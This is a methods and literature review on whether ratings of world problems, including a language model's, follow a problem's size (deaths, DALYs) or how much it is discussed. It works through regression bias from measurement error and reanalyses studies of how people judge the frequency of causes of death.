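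The choice of source can also change how the problems rank. A count of English text misses French writing about malaria, where the usual word is "paludisme". Newspapers favor events, while medical journals cover many diseases that newspapers ignore. Schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, probably ranks much higher in journals than in the news. A model's training text usually contains both kinds of writing, in proportions its developer chose, so a news count alone may be a poor measure of the discussion the model learned from. Separate counts for news and science would show which one the ratings follow.

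### Deaths and news coverage in the United States

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the website of Fox News. The 15 causes were the 12 leading ones plus drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism, and together they accounted for 76 percent of deaths that year.

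Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of the deaths on the list but got 7 percent of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times. Coverage in the three outlets differed far less from one outlet to another than it did from the death figures.

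In a methods document with the same title, Acisu (2025) describes how the team counted articles in Media Cloud, an open archive of online news. An article had to contain a keyword for the cause of death and a combination of related words within 1,000 words of each other. The second condition removed passing mentions and often cut the count by half or more. Many of the removed articles were obituaries, which name a cause of death without discussing it. The count for COVID-19 fell by the largest proportion, because many articles mentioned the pandemic only as background to stories about schools, politics or the economy. The query for stroke excluded articles that mentioned golf.

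Several of these choices affect the ratios. The ratio of 18,000 for terrorism compares coverage that includes conflicts abroad with only the 16 deaths in the United States. The query for Alzheimer's disease includes "dementia", while the death figure covers Alzheimer's alone. The keyword list for cancer has 21 terms and the one for Alzheimer's has two.

The published query for heart disease also has "hease", apparently for "disease", and "hypotension" where the keyword list has "hypertension". If the team ran it as printed, it missed articles that repeat "heart disease" but use none of the other terms. In the death data, the first version counted overdoses twice, once separately and once under accidents. The correction three days later lowered accidents' share from 9.5 to 7.8 percent.

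These errors are too small to overturn the main result, since heart disease would need about ten times as much coverage in the *New York Times* to match its share of deaths. The team repeated the count on more than 200 American news sources and found similar shares, with more coverage of cancer and COVID-19 and slightly less of terrorism. A regression is more sensitive to such errors, because the coefficient on discussion depends only on the part of discussion that magnitude doesn't predict.

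### Measuring magnitude

A count of deaths is the simplest measure of magnitude, but it treats a death at 5 like a death at 85 and ignores illness that doesn't kill. DALYs include both by adding two quantities:

- years of life lost = deaths × standard life expectancy at the age of death
- years lived with disability = people with the condition × disability weight

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. If five people live for a year with a condition weighted 0.2, they lose one DALY between them.

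The standard source for DALYs is the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD). Its 2023 edition, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, covers 204 countries and territories. It estimates that the world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023, 1.81 billion to early death and 990 million to disability. Low back pain accounts for 70.4 million but kills almost nobody, so switching from deaths to DALYs moves it from the bottom of a researcher's list to near the top.

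For each estimate, the GBD researchers draw 250 plausible values and report their mean, with a 95 percent uncertainty interval that excludes the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of the draws. For ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, the estimate is 193 million DALYs with an interval from 176 to 209 million. The estimate for malaria is much less certain. *Global, regional, and national disease burden of arthropod-borne diseases*, which uses the previous edition of the GBD, gives 55.2 million DALYs for 2021 with an interval from 21.8 to 108.3 million, so the upper limit is about five times the lower one.

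Some neglected diseases have no estimate in the GBD. According to *The health and economic burden of podoconiosis in East Africa*, one is podoconiosis, a swelling of the legs in people who walk barefoot on irritant volcanic soil. The World Health Organization added it to its list of neglected tropical diseases in 2011. *Estimation of the global burden of tungiasis in endemic countries* presents what it describes as the first burden estimate for tungiasis, in which sand fleas burrow into the skin. The estimate is about 380,000 DALYs a year, or 575,000 with accompanying illnesses.

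Even established estimates differ. The tungiasis paper cites 1.64 to 2.19 million DALYs for schistosomiasis, while the podoconiosis review cites 3.5 million for 2015. Some of the difference may reflect a real decline.

If the researcher drops every problem without a burden figure, she loses mostly problems that few people write about, and she needs those to separate size from discussion. The intervals also don't cover harms that a DALY leaves out. *Identifying gaps in the care and management of NTD morbidity* argues that the usual figure of 19 million DALYs a year for chronic neglected tropical diseases is probably too low, because it doesn't fully count long-term illness, stigma, social exclusion and psychological harm.

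### Logarithms and ranks

Deaths and article counts are both spread very unevenly across causes. On Our World in Data's list, heart disease killed roughly 680,000 people and terrorism killed 16. A regression on the raw numbers would depend almost entirely on heart disease and cancer, because the other 13 causes lie close together near the bottom of the scale.

Taking logarithms turns equal ratios into equal distances, so the step from 1,000 deaths to 10,000 is as large as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. Logarithms also suit a rating scale better, because a judge who rated causes in proportion to deaths and gave heart disease 100 would have to give terrorism 0.002.

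Zero has no logarithm, so researchers often add a constant to every count, and the size of the constant changes the measured gap between problems. Adding 1 puts a problem with no articles one tenfold step below a problem with nine articles, while adding 0.1 puts it almost two steps below.

Ranks can handle zeros and extreme values, but they discard the distances between values. Heart disease and cancer, which killed similar numbers of people, are one rank apart. So are homicide and terrorism, although homicide killed more than a thousand times as many people as terrorism did. It is sensible to run the regression once with logarithms and once with ranks, and to distrust a result that appears in only one.

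### How an error in magnitude becomes an effect of discussion

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream sales to show how measurement error can create false effects. On hot days people buy more ice cream and more people drown in swimming pools, so sales and drownings correlate. Controlling for temperature should remove the correlation. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated 120 summer days and controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt. The ratings had a reliability of .40, meaning that 40 percent of their variance reflected the temperature and the rest was error. The correlation fell from .49 to .33 but stayed significant, whereas controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −.02. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, controlling for the ratings left a significant false effect of ice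 cream sales on drownings 92 percent of the time.

In the case of world problems, magnitude is the temperature and discussion is the ice cream. Suppose a judge's ratings depend only on true magnitude and correlate with it at .90, and discussion correlates with true magnitude at .70. The correct coefficient of discussion is zero. But the researcher has only a burden figure with reliability λ, whose errors are random. The correlations she observes are

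- ratings with the burden figure = .90 × √λ
- discussion with the burden figure = .70 × √λ
- ratings with discussion = .90 × .70 = .63

The error weakens the first two correlations and leaves the third as it was. The regression formula then gives

false coefficient of discussion = .9 × .7 × (1 − λ) / (1 − λ × .49)

If λ is .80, this is .126 / .608, or about .21. This happens because problems with the same burden figure still differ in true magnitude. The more discussed ones tend to be larger than their figures indicate, and the judge rates them higher because they are larger.

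| Reliability of the burden figure | Coefficient of magnitude | False coefficient of discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | .90 | .00 |
| .90 | .78 | .11 |
| .80 | .68 | .21 |
| .70 | .58 | .29 |
| .60 | .50 | .36 |
| .49 | .42 | .42 |

At a reliability of .49, the burden figure tracks true magnitude no better than discussion does, so the two coefficients are equal, as on the first list of 40 problems. At any lower reliability, discussion gets the larger coefficient even though the judge ignores it.

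With a reliability of .80, adding items makes the false coefficient more likely to be significant, because the estimate stays at .21 on average while its standard error shrinks. It is significant about 40 percent of the time with 40 items, about 80 percent with 100, and practically always with 400.

Westfall and Yarkoni found the same pattern across a wide range of conditions. With correlations of .3 and 3,000 cases, a regression finds a false effect 16 percent of the time when reliability is .80 and 48 percent of the time when it is .40, instead of the intended 5 percent. The problem is usually worst when reliability is between .3 and .7, because measures less reliable than that correlate too weakly with anything to produce a significant result.

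Reporting estimates instead of significance tests doesn't solve the problem either. In one of their examples with 100 cases, the true partial correlation is .01, but the average estimate is .22, and 95 percent of the estimates lie between .02 and .40.

Using the wrong scale can have the same effect as a measurement error. Suppose the judge rates problems by the logarithm of deaths, deaths follow a bell curve on that scale, and one standard deviation is a factor of three. Raw deaths then correlate with their logarithm at only .72, so entering raw deaths gives the same coefficients as entering the logarithm measured with a reliability of .52. Even though every death figure is correct, discussion gets a false coefficient of .41.

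### The better-measured predictor tends to win

Error in measuring discussion can also create a false effect of magnitude. Suppose the ratings depend only on the true amount of discussion and correlate with it at .90, the researcher knows magnitude exactly, and her article count has a reliability of .80. Magnitude then gets a false coefficient of .21.

If the judge uses both magnitude and discussion, measurement error shifts credit to the predictor with the better measure. For example, suppose both true coefficients are .50 and the predictors correlate at .70. If the burden figure has a reliability of .60 and the article count .90, the regression gives coefficients of .33 for magnitude and .64 for discussion. A reader would conclude that discussion matters about twice as much, when the two matter equally.

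Two significant coefficients don't prove that there are two influences. Westfall and Yarkoni consider two noisy measures of a single quantity that correlates with the outcome at .5. Each measure has a reliability of .80. With 300 cases, both measures have significant coefficients more than 65 percent of the time.

When a model's training text is public, researchers can count mentions almost exactly, while burden figures may be off by a factor of two. This difference in accuracy favors the discussion hypothesis. For a closed model, researchers have to use news counts or page views, which may be only loosely related to what was in the training text, and this may favor the magnitude hypothesis instead. Two studies of very similar models could therefore reach opposite conclusions because the training text was available for only one of the models.

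What counts as an error also depends on which magnitude the judge could have followed. If a language model's training text mostly repeats GBD estimates, those estimates are the right predictor even where they are inaccurate. Reliability here means how closely the researcher's figures match the ones in the text, which may come from other years or organizations.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to use several measures of the same thing. If two burden figures have independent errors and a reliability of .80 each, their average has a reliability of .89, and the false coefficient of discussion falls from .21 to .12. The correlation between the two figures is also an estimate of their reliability. But different organizations often start from the same surveys and death registers, so their figures share errors and the correlation between them overstates their reliability.

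A *latent-variable model* treats true magnitude as an unobserved quantity that causes the observed figures. It estimates the error in each figure from how well the figures agree, and relates the ratings to the unobserved quantity. Westfall and Yarkoni compared this approach with ordinary regression on data from 604 people who had filled out two personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things. Both questionnaires measure extraversion, in theory the same trait, so neither score should help predict behavior once the other is known. Yet both scores seemed to matter for many kinds of behavior in ordinary regression, and for almost none in the latent-variable model.

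If there is only one measure, the researcher can assume a reliability, correct for it, and repeat this over a range of values. Let *m* and *r* be the burden figure's observed correlations with the ratings and with discussion, and let *d* be the correlation of the ratings with discussion. Then

corrected coefficient of discussion = (λ*d* − *mr*) / (λ − *r*²)

On the .70 list of the previous section, *m* is .80, *d* is .75 and *r* is .70. The coefficient of discussion is .37 if the burden figures are perfect, .28 if their reliability is .90, and .13 if it is .80. The coefficient reaches zero at a reliability of about .75, so the evidence for the mixed case on that list holds only if the burden figures are more reliable than that. The coefficient of magnitude likewise reaches zero if the article count has a reliability of about .66.

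The uncertainty intervals help to choose a range for λ. Suppose every burden figure on a list were as uncertain as malaria's. The reliability would be about .97 if a standard deviation of true burden were a factor of ten, and about .74 if it were a factor of two. So the same data source can be good enough for a list that runs from tungiasis to heart disease but too poor for a list of major killers, which are closer in size. These reliabilities are upper limits, because the intervals leave out harms that DALYs don't measure.

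Correcting for measurement error requires more items, because the size of the correction is uncertain. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations, the predictor of interest had a partial correlation of .3 with the outcome and a correlation of .7 with the control variable. Detecting the effect 80 percent of the time took about 80 cases when the control variable was measured perfectly, 180 when its reliability was .80, and 1,200 when its reliability was .40, a number that few lists of world problems reach.

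These corrections also assume that the errors are unrelated to discussion. If officials undercount cases of diseases that nobody writes about, a judge who knew the true sizes would rate those diseases higher than their burden figures imply. The coefficient on discussion would then be too low.

### Discussion as evidence of unmeasured magnitude

Even a real, well-measured effect of discussion might not be a bias. People may discuss a problem because of something that annual deaths or DALYs leave out. A new strain of influenza may kill few people this year but millions in a bad year (tail risk). A problem may be growing, or it may be unusually tractable, meaning that effort would do a lot of good. A judge's high ratings of such problems may reflect their importance better than DALYs do.

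The formula for the false coefficient supports this objection. Let "true magnitude" mean everything that ought to make a problem important, and let annual DALYs measure it with a reliability of .80. A judge whose ratings depend only on true magnitude, and correlate with it at .90 as before, then produces the same coefficient of .21 for discussion. A judge who knows only the annual DALYs and the amount of discussion would be less accurate if they ignored discussion, because the best linear estimate of true magnitude gives DALYs a weight of .75 and discussion a weight of .23.

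The researcher can test part of the objection by adding the missing qualities to the regression. Growth is the easiest to add, because the GBD reports changes over time. Between 2010 and 2023, the age-adjusted DALY rate rose by 63 percent for anxiety disorders and fell by 49 percent for diarrhoeal diseases, according to *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries*. If adding growth lowers the coefficient on discussion, growth accounted for part of that coefficient.

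Some evidence suggests that news coverage is a poor guide to whether a problem is growing. An Our World in Data article cites a 2025 study by Isch as finding that changes in death rates account for a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage. The article also notes that in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said crime had risen over the past year, although crime fell a lot over that period. It attributes the pattern of coverage to novelty and to victims with a name and a story, neither of which makes a problem larger.

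Tail risk is a better defense of the attention that terrorism gets, because 2023 was a quiet year for it in the United States. Spreading the nearly 3,000 deaths of September 11, 2001 over the 23 years from 2001 to 2023 adds about 130 deaths a year to the 16. Terrorism's share of *New York Times* coverage would then still be about 2,000 times its share of deaths, down from 18,000 times. But this calculation includes only an attack that happened. Someone who fears a nuclear or biological attack could expect a much higher toll, and records of past deaths can't disprove that estimate.

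Estimates of tail risk and tractability exist for few problems and are often rough. Adding them to the regression reduces the false effect of discussion only to the extent that they are reliable, and each added predictor makes the estimated coefficients less precise when the list of problems is short. If discussion still has a positive coefficient, a defender of the ratings can always suggest another unmeasured quality that might explain it.

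Researchers can avoid some of this by asking a narrower question, such as how many DALYs each problem caused in 2023, because tail risk and tractability are irrelevant to the answer. If the GBD figures are accurate, a judge who gives higher figures for more discussed problems of the same size is making an error. But this shows only that discussion distorts the judge's estimates of size. Whether it also distorts ratings of importance depends partly on how much weight future or unlikely harms should get, which is a question of values as well as measurement.

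## Studies of how people judge causes of death

In the mid-1970s, psychologists in Eugene, Oregon, asked people how common various causes of death were, not how important. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) compared their answers with death statistics and with coverage in the local newspaper. The study became the standard evidence that the news distorts people's beliefs about how common different causes of death are. A reanalysis published in 2024 found that evidence much weaker than its reputation suggests.

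### Forty-one causes of death

The list had 41 causes, from smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, to heart disease. It also included totals for all accidents, all cancer and all disease. In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters saw 106 pairs of causes. For each pair, they said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely.

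People usually chose correctly if one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but some of their mistakes were large. Stroke killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 percent of the students chose it. Asthma killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes, but most students thought tornadoes killed more. The League members, whom the researchers had chosen as some of the best-informed citizens in town, made much the same mistakes. The two groups' percentages of correct answers correlated at .93 across the pairs, so the errors were not random guesses.

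In another experiment, 74 students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. The researchers told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year, and told the other 34 that electrocution kills 1,000. After removing four people with extreme answers, they took the geometric mean of the estimates within each group.

The estimates were too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. The motor vehicle group estimated 379 deaths from botulism (the true figure was 2) and 2,138 from diabetes (the true figure was 38,950). Lichtenstein and colleagues call this flattening the *primary bias*. On a logarithmic scale, the average estimates still correlated with the true frequencies at .89 in one group and .91 in the other. These correlations are less impressive than they look. The most common cause on the list killed more than a million times as many people as the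 rarest, so someone with only a rough idea of the order would still produce estimates that correlated highly with the true frequencies.

Causes that were equally frequent also got very different estimates, which the researchers call the *secondary bias*. They fitted a curve that predicted the estimates from the true frequencies and measured the bias as each cause's distance from the curve. Accidents, floods, tornadoes, pregnancy and cancer were above the curve in both groups, while diabetes, heart disease, tuberculosis, asthma and smallpox vaccination were below it. The distances in the two groups correlated at .91.

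A cause can lie above the curve even when people underestimated it. The electrocution group put motor vehicle deaths at 33,884, when the true number was 55,350. The curve predicts an estimate of only about 5,900 for a cause that common, so the group's estimate was almost six times the predicted one. This is the right comparison for testing the discussion hypothesis because it shows which causes get higher estimates than equally common ones. But the large positive residual is easy to misread as a claim that people exaggerate the number of traffic deaths.

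### Eight predictors of the errors

To explain the estimates and the residuals, the researchers collected eight measures of each cause. A new group of 61 students rated how often they had heard about it in the media, with separate ratings for it as a cause of death and as a cause of suffering. They also said whether anyone they knew had died or suffered from it. The researchers went through 184 days of the *Eugene Register-Guard* from 1975, counting the deaths reported from each cause and measuring the coverage in square inches. The last two measures were estimates of how many people die in a single fatal episode and how likely the condition is to kill someone who has it.

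The newspaper never mentioned a death from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. It reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides and gave them 15 times as much space, although homicide killed 23 percent fewer people. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, two of the same researchers, published a fuller analysis of newspaper coverage in 1979. A passage from it, quoted in *Charting Death*, reports that there were about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases together, and that the homicide articles were more than twice as long. It also states that diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide, but the rates in the 1978 paper give a ratio of about 92.

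Lichtenstein and colleagues then ran eight stepwise regressions, which add significant predictors one at a time. They warned that such regressions are unstable when the predictors are strongly correlated, and reported only the predictors that appeared in both groups of judges. For the residuals of the direct estimates, these were the newspaper count and the number of people killed in one episode. For the residuals of the paired comparisons, they were rated media coverage of deaths, deaths among people the raters knew, and the chance of dying from the condition. The newspaper count therefore helped to explain errors in people's numerical estimates, but did not consistently help to explain errors in their comparisons of two causes.

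The regressions that predicted the estimates left out true frequency. A predictor could therefore enter these regressions just by being higher for common causes, so they can't separate the two hypotheses. For the regressions on residuals, the researchers removed the effect of true frequency from the estimates but not from the predictors, which puts any predictor that correlates with true frequency at a disadvantage.

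The newspaper count correlated at .59 with the motor vehicle group's residuals, more than any other measure, while rated media coverage of deaths correlated at only .45. If true frequency is removed from both the judgments and the coverage measures, using a straight line instead of the curve, both partial correlations are .62. The newspaper count appeared to predict errors better mostly because it was less closely related to true frequency.

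### True frequency and coverage in one regression

The paper reports all the correlations needed to regress people's estimates on both true frequency and the newspaper count. In the motor vehicle group, the estimates correlated at .89 with true frequency and .56 with the newspaper count, and the two predictors correlated at .33 with each other. The resulting standardized coefficients are .79 for true frequency and .30 for the count. Multicollinearity is hardly a problem here, because the variance inflation factor is only 1.12.

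| Measure of discussion | Coefficient of true frequency | Coefficient of discussion | 95% interval for discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths reported in the newspaper | .79 | .30 | .17 to .43 |
| Square inches of coverage | .83 | .21 | .07 to .35 |
| Rated media coverage of deaths | .58 | .42 | .25 to .60 |
| Logarithm of deaths reported | .70 | .33 | .17 to .48 |
| The same, without four causes | .81 | .18 | .02 to .35 |

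Every row of the table supports the mixed case, and true frequency always has the larger coefficient. The electrocution group gives nearly the same results, with coefficients for true frequency and discussion of .82 and .27 using the newspaper count, and .60 and .41 using the ratings. But the coefficient of discussion is more than twice as large in one row as in another, even though both rows use the same judges' estimates.

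The coefficient for true frequency exceeds the one for discussion by much less when the ratings replace the count. The ratings correlate at .85 with the estimates and at .74 with true frequency. They may be a better measure of exposure, since they cover television, radio and magazines as well as newspapers, while the count comes from one local paper over half a year. An unreliable count would make the coefficient for discussion too low. If the logarithm of the count had a reliability of .70, for example, the corrected coefficients would be about .55 for true frequency and .50 for discussion.

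The ratings may also be circular. Few people keep track of how often they have heard about emphysema. A student asked to rate this may reason that emphysema is common and that she must therefore have heard about it often. Her rating would then be partly a second estimate of frequency, and it would correlate with other people's estimates even if the media influenced no one. The raters and the estimators were different students, but they came from the same campus and probably shared many beliefs. This would help explain why the ratings correlated more strongly with the estimates than with the true frequencies, and only moderately with the newspaper counts, although the instructions had stressed newspapers.

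The published correlations also use the raw newspaper count, in which the 715 deaths from accidents far exceed most other entries. Adding 1 to each count (some are zero) and taking the logarithm raises the count's correlation with true frequency from .33 to .58 and its correlation with the estimates from .56 to .73. The coefficient of discussion hardly changes because both correlations rise.

A few items affect the result more than the choice of scale does. All accidents, all cancer and all disease are totals that include other items on the list. The researchers gave the motor vehicle group the number of motor vehicle deaths, so that group never estimated it. When the last row of the table leaves out these four causes, the coefficient of discussion falls from .33 to .18, so almost half of the apparent effect comes from them.

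Even the remaining effect may not come from reading newspapers. Editors print stories about dramatic deaths, and people may remember dramatic deaths more easily wherever they learn about them. Drama would then affect both coverage and judgment. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest both explanations and a third, that students rarely know people who have died of stroke or diabetes but may well know someone who died in a car accident. Their data don't distinguish among the three explanations.

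### Warnings that did not help

The researchers also tested whether a warning would help people correct for any influence of publicity. They used 31 of the pairs, including 21 that students in the first experiment had badly misjudged. They warned 30 students not to let their answers be affected by how easy a cause of death was to imagine, how memorable it was or how much publicity it got in the media, and gave 22 others no warning. The warned students had the highest percentage of correct answers on 10 pairs, the unwarned students on 12 and the students from the first experiment on 9.

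In a second attempt, with an easier task, the researchers showed 56 students 19 pairs that earlier students had misjudged, along with the earlier average answers, and asked them to improve on those answers. About half of the students also read an explanation of the likely sources of error, with worked examples. Lichtenstein and colleagues reported that 53.8 percent of the answers from students who read the explanation were closer to the truth than the earlier average, compared with 52.4 percent from those who did not.

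This failure doesn't help to choose between the hypotheses. A warning about publicity could fail to help people misled by coverage if they couldn't tell how much of their impression came from it. It also wouldn't help people whose errors came from somewhere else, such as the ages of their friends.

### Mentions, acquaintances and a rough tally

In the 1978 study, newspaper coverage was one of eight predictors. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) instead specified several ways people could judge frequencies and derived predictions from each. In the first, people keep a roughly accurate tally of deaths, and their judgments shrink only slightly toward the average. In the second, they recall cases among their family, friends and acquaintances. In the third, which is closest to the discussion hypothesis, they go by how easily they process the name of a risk,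 which depends on how often they have encountered it. A fourth account, in which people know only the averages for broad categories such as diseases and accidents, predicted judgments poorly throughout.

The researchers estimated how often people see the name of each cause of death by counting mentions in a 1.2-billion-word archive of German text, mostly newspapers. Forty people listed the deaths they could recall among acquaintances. Another 45 chose the more common cause in each of the 106 pairs from 1978 and were right 71 percent of the time, about as often as the Americans had been. Other groups did the same with new cases of cancers and of infectious diseases. A second study covered every possible pair from the full lists of cancers and infections.

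The table shows how well each account predicted the share of people who chose correctly, as a rank correlation across pairs.

| | 1978 list | Cancers, first study | Infections, first study | Cancers, second study | Infections, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough tally of true frequency | .67 | .66 | .49 | .34 | .61 |
| Cases among acquaintances | .67 | .64 | .40 | .77 | .67 |
| Mentions in print | .43 | .80 | −.25 | .79 | .29 |

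Mentions predicted choices between cancers better than true frequency did, but predicted choices between infections much worse. Among the cancers, Germany had 46,248 new cases of breast cancer a year and 33,373 of colon cancer, but the median estimates were 35,000 and 8,000. Whether a study supported the discussion hypothesis would therefore have depended on which of the two kinds of disease it covered. On the 1978 list, coverage did worse than both alternatives.

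Hertwig and colleagues concluded that the rough-tally and recall-from-acquaintances accounts did best overall, and that the data hardly distinguished the two. On the 1978 list, the number of recalled deaths correlated at .77 with true frequency, so the two accounts made similar predictions. They also tested the accounts separately rather than together in a regression, so the correlations don't show whether mentions add anything once true frequency is known.

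In the second study, they tried to get around this by looking at *critical items*, pairs for which two accounts predicted different choices. They measured ease of processing by how fast each person recognized a name, rather than by how often the name appeared in print. For cancers, recall from acquaintances best explained the choices of 22 of the 31 people they could classify, ease of processing explained 7 and the rough tally 2. For infections, the rough tally best explained the choices of 17 of 26. But recall from acquaintances gave a prediction for only 24 percent of the pairs in this study, because most people couldn't think of anyone who had had either disease.

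### Pachur's test of the claim about dramatic risks

Textbooks usually cite the 1978 study for the more specific claim that people overestimate dramatic risks and underestimate undramatic ones because media coverage is skewed the same way. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, points out that the original researchers never tested this difference statistically. They described the pattern they saw in which causes fell above and below the curve.

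He searched 816 articles that cited the study and found only two that had collected both estimates and measures of coverage for at least half of the original causes. These were the German study by Hertwig and colleagues and a 2012 Swiss study by Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann. With the original data, he had three datasets, from 74, 45 and 85 people.

The measures of coverage differ. The Swiss participants reported how many deaths from each cause they could recall from news and entertainment media, while the German measure was the number of mentions in print. For the American data, Pachur's main analysis used students' ratings of how often they had heard about each cause. These ratings can be criticized as circular.

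Pachur gave each cause of death a relative rank for its actual frequency, one for its coverage and one for people's estimates. A cause's relative rank is the share of the other causes that rank below it, so it runs from 0 to 1. Subtracting the actual rank from each of the other two shows how much too high or too low the cause ranks in coverage and in people's estimates.

He then classed 22 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, using remarks by the original researchers. Some of those remarks describe the causes that people had overestimated as "sensational", so the classification favors the old claim when it is tested on the old data. As a check, Pachur asked 250 Americans to rate how dramatic each cause was. Their average ratings correlated with the classification at .70.

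Coverage favored dramatic causes of death. Relative to their actual rank, dramatic causes ranked .256 higher in coverage than undramatic ones across the three datasets, or about ten places on a list of 41. In people's estimates, the difference was .032, or about one place, with a 95 percent interval from −.029 to .093.

Pachur reports most of his evidence as *Bayes factors*, which measure how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. Values below 1 therefore favor the absence of an effect. On his scale, values from 3 to 10 are moderate evidence for an effect, and values from 1/10 to 1/3 are moderate evidence against one. For the overestimation of dramatic causes, the classification gives a Bayes factor of 8.2 in the original 1978 data, 0.22 in both the German and the Swiss data, and 0.14 overall. So the well-known pattern appears in the 1978 estimates but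 not in the German or Swiss ones.

A further regression bears more directly than the result on drama on whether people's estimates follow the size of a problem or how much it is discussed. It predicts the rank of people's estimates from the actual rank, the rank in coverage and the rank by number of cases among acquaintances. Across the three datasets, the Bayes factor for coverage was 0.17, which means that the data are about six times more probable if coverage has no effect of its own. The Bayes factor for cases among acquaintances was 119.77, in favor of an effect. Pachur calls the 0.17 strong evidence against a link with coverage, but it is moderate on his own scale.

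Coverage was related to people's estimates only in the American data. One possible reason is that American coverage was less distorted in the 1970s and so gave people better information. Pachur checked this by predicting each cause's rank in coverage from its actual rank. The coefficient was .74 for both the American and German data and .48 for the Swiss, so less distorted coverage can't explain why only the Americans' estimates followed coverage. A simpler explanation may be that only the American data used ratings of exposure.

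Pachur suggests that people discount what they know from the media because they don't trust it as a sample, and rely instead on deaths among people they know. This would be sensible, because cases among acquaintances follow actual frequency more closely than coverage does, with coefficients of .92, .77 and .80. Coverage may also have predicted people's judgments less well because the researchers measured it less accurately. That is plausible for the German data, where they measured coverage by counting phrases in a text archive, but measured cases among acquaintances by asking people to recall them. It is less plausible for the Swiss data, because both measures were numbers of recalled cases and the link with acquaintances was especially strong.

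### Three datasets on one list

The three datasets come from different countries but use the same list of causes, so they are not three independent tests. Recruiting new participants or rewording the question adds no new causes. The true frequencies are nearly the same too, since German and American death rates for the listed causes correlate at .99. The German results for cancers, where mentions predicted people's judgments better than true frequency did, suggest that the choice of list can matter a great deal.

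The original researchers also left out obscure causes, so the list says little about problems that few people have heard of.

An appendix to Pachur's paper adds eight datasets in which people estimated deaths, without any measure of coverage. None of them clearly shows that people overestimate dramatic causes, but when Pachur combined all 11 datasets, a small effect in that direction appeared. Each additional point of rated drama, on a scale from 1 to 9, raised a cause's rank in the estimates by .034 relative to its actual rank, with an interval from .007 to .062. The figure for coverage in the three main datasets is .145, about four times as large. The Bayes factor for the combined effect on estimates is 0.67, which is inconclusive. Pachur's subtitle, "Biased media, but unbiased minds", is therefore stronger than his evidence. The data rule out the idea that people fully reproduce the bias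 in coverage, but not that they share a milder version of it.

Ranks may hide some of this effect because they discard the distances between estimates. Pachur accepts that ranks are a conservative measure, but notes that they detected the pattern in the 1978 data.

People may avoid the bias in the news by thinking of deaths among people they know. A language model has only written accounts of such deaths, and these may also favor dramatic ones. A model may still give mortality tables more weight than news reports, but the studies of people give no reason to expect it.

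### Words, jobs and national populations

Lichtenstein and colleagues compared judgments about causes of death with judgments in other areas by repeating their first experiment with pairs of English words and pairs of occupations. The judged ratios correlated with the true ratios at .90 for words and .81 for occupations, compared with .69 for students judging causes of death. Words are unusual because how often a reader meets a word nearly matches how common it is in writing, so someone who judged words purely by exposure would be right. The researchers suggest that deaths are harder to judge because people encounter fewer of them and get a biased sample.

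National populations resemble world problems more closely, because a large country may get little coverage. The psychologists Norman Brown and Robert Siegler proposed in 1993 that estimates of such quantities depend on two kinds of knowledge. *Mapping knowledge* is knowing the order of the items, and *metric knowledge* is knowing roughly how large the numbers are. A person may know that Brazil has more people than Chile and still be wrong about both populations by a factor of ten.

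Hertwig and colleagues compared people's estimates of health risks with estimates of the populations of 112 countries. The average error was .49 of an order of magnitude in both cases, or a factor of about three. For health risks, the order of a typical person's estimates correlated with the true order at around .50, which is also about the same as in other areas. People thus seem to know about as much about the sizes of health risks as about other large numbers. The two sets of errors could still have different sources. To find out whether people overestimate the populations of countries that are often in the news, researchers would have to compare the estimates with news coverage.

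In the studies of deaths, correlations and ranks measure only mapping knowledge, or how well people know which causes kill more than others. The primary bias is the tendency to overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. For example, people put botulism at hundreds of deaths and diabetes at a few thousand. This bias is mainly an error of metric knowledge, or knowledge of how large the numbers are, and would leave every rank unchanged if it were the only error.

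### From frequency to importance

Participants in all of these studies judged frequency, so the studies don't test whether coverage affects how important people consider a problem. People who know that suicide kills more people than homicide may still consider homicide more important, perhaps because one person does it to another or because the police could prevent it. Coverage could also make people consider a problem more important without changing their estimate of its size.

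Hertwig and colleagues quote William Simpson, the medical officer of health for Aberdeen, as writing in 1882 that people dreaded the least fatal diseases most. Measles, whooping cough and scarlet fever killed many, but he thought people had become used to them because they were so common. If he was right, greater magnitude reduced concern about these diseases.

Pachur describes the evidence on the link between media coverage and fear as mixed. He cites a 1986 study in which Americans and Hungarians worried about different risks, in line with differences in their media. Another study followed coverage and perceived risk over time and found no link between changes in the two. He also says that his results do not challenge the evidence, from a separate line of research, that news affects public priorities.

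A researcher could ask the same people to estimate the deaths from each cause and rate its importance. If discussion predicts the ratings only because it inflates the estimates, its coefficient should drop to near zero once the regression includes those estimates. If the coefficient stays well above zero, discussion is related to rated importance in some other way, and giving participants correct death figures would not remove the difference in ratings between more and less discussed causes.

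## Choosing problems for which coverage and burden diverge

A researcher who can't add problems to her list can replace some of them with discordant ones, such as a deadly disease that newspapers ignore. Discordant problems distinguish between the hypotheses much faster than others do. How many a list contains depends on who drew it up and why.

### The list determines the correlation

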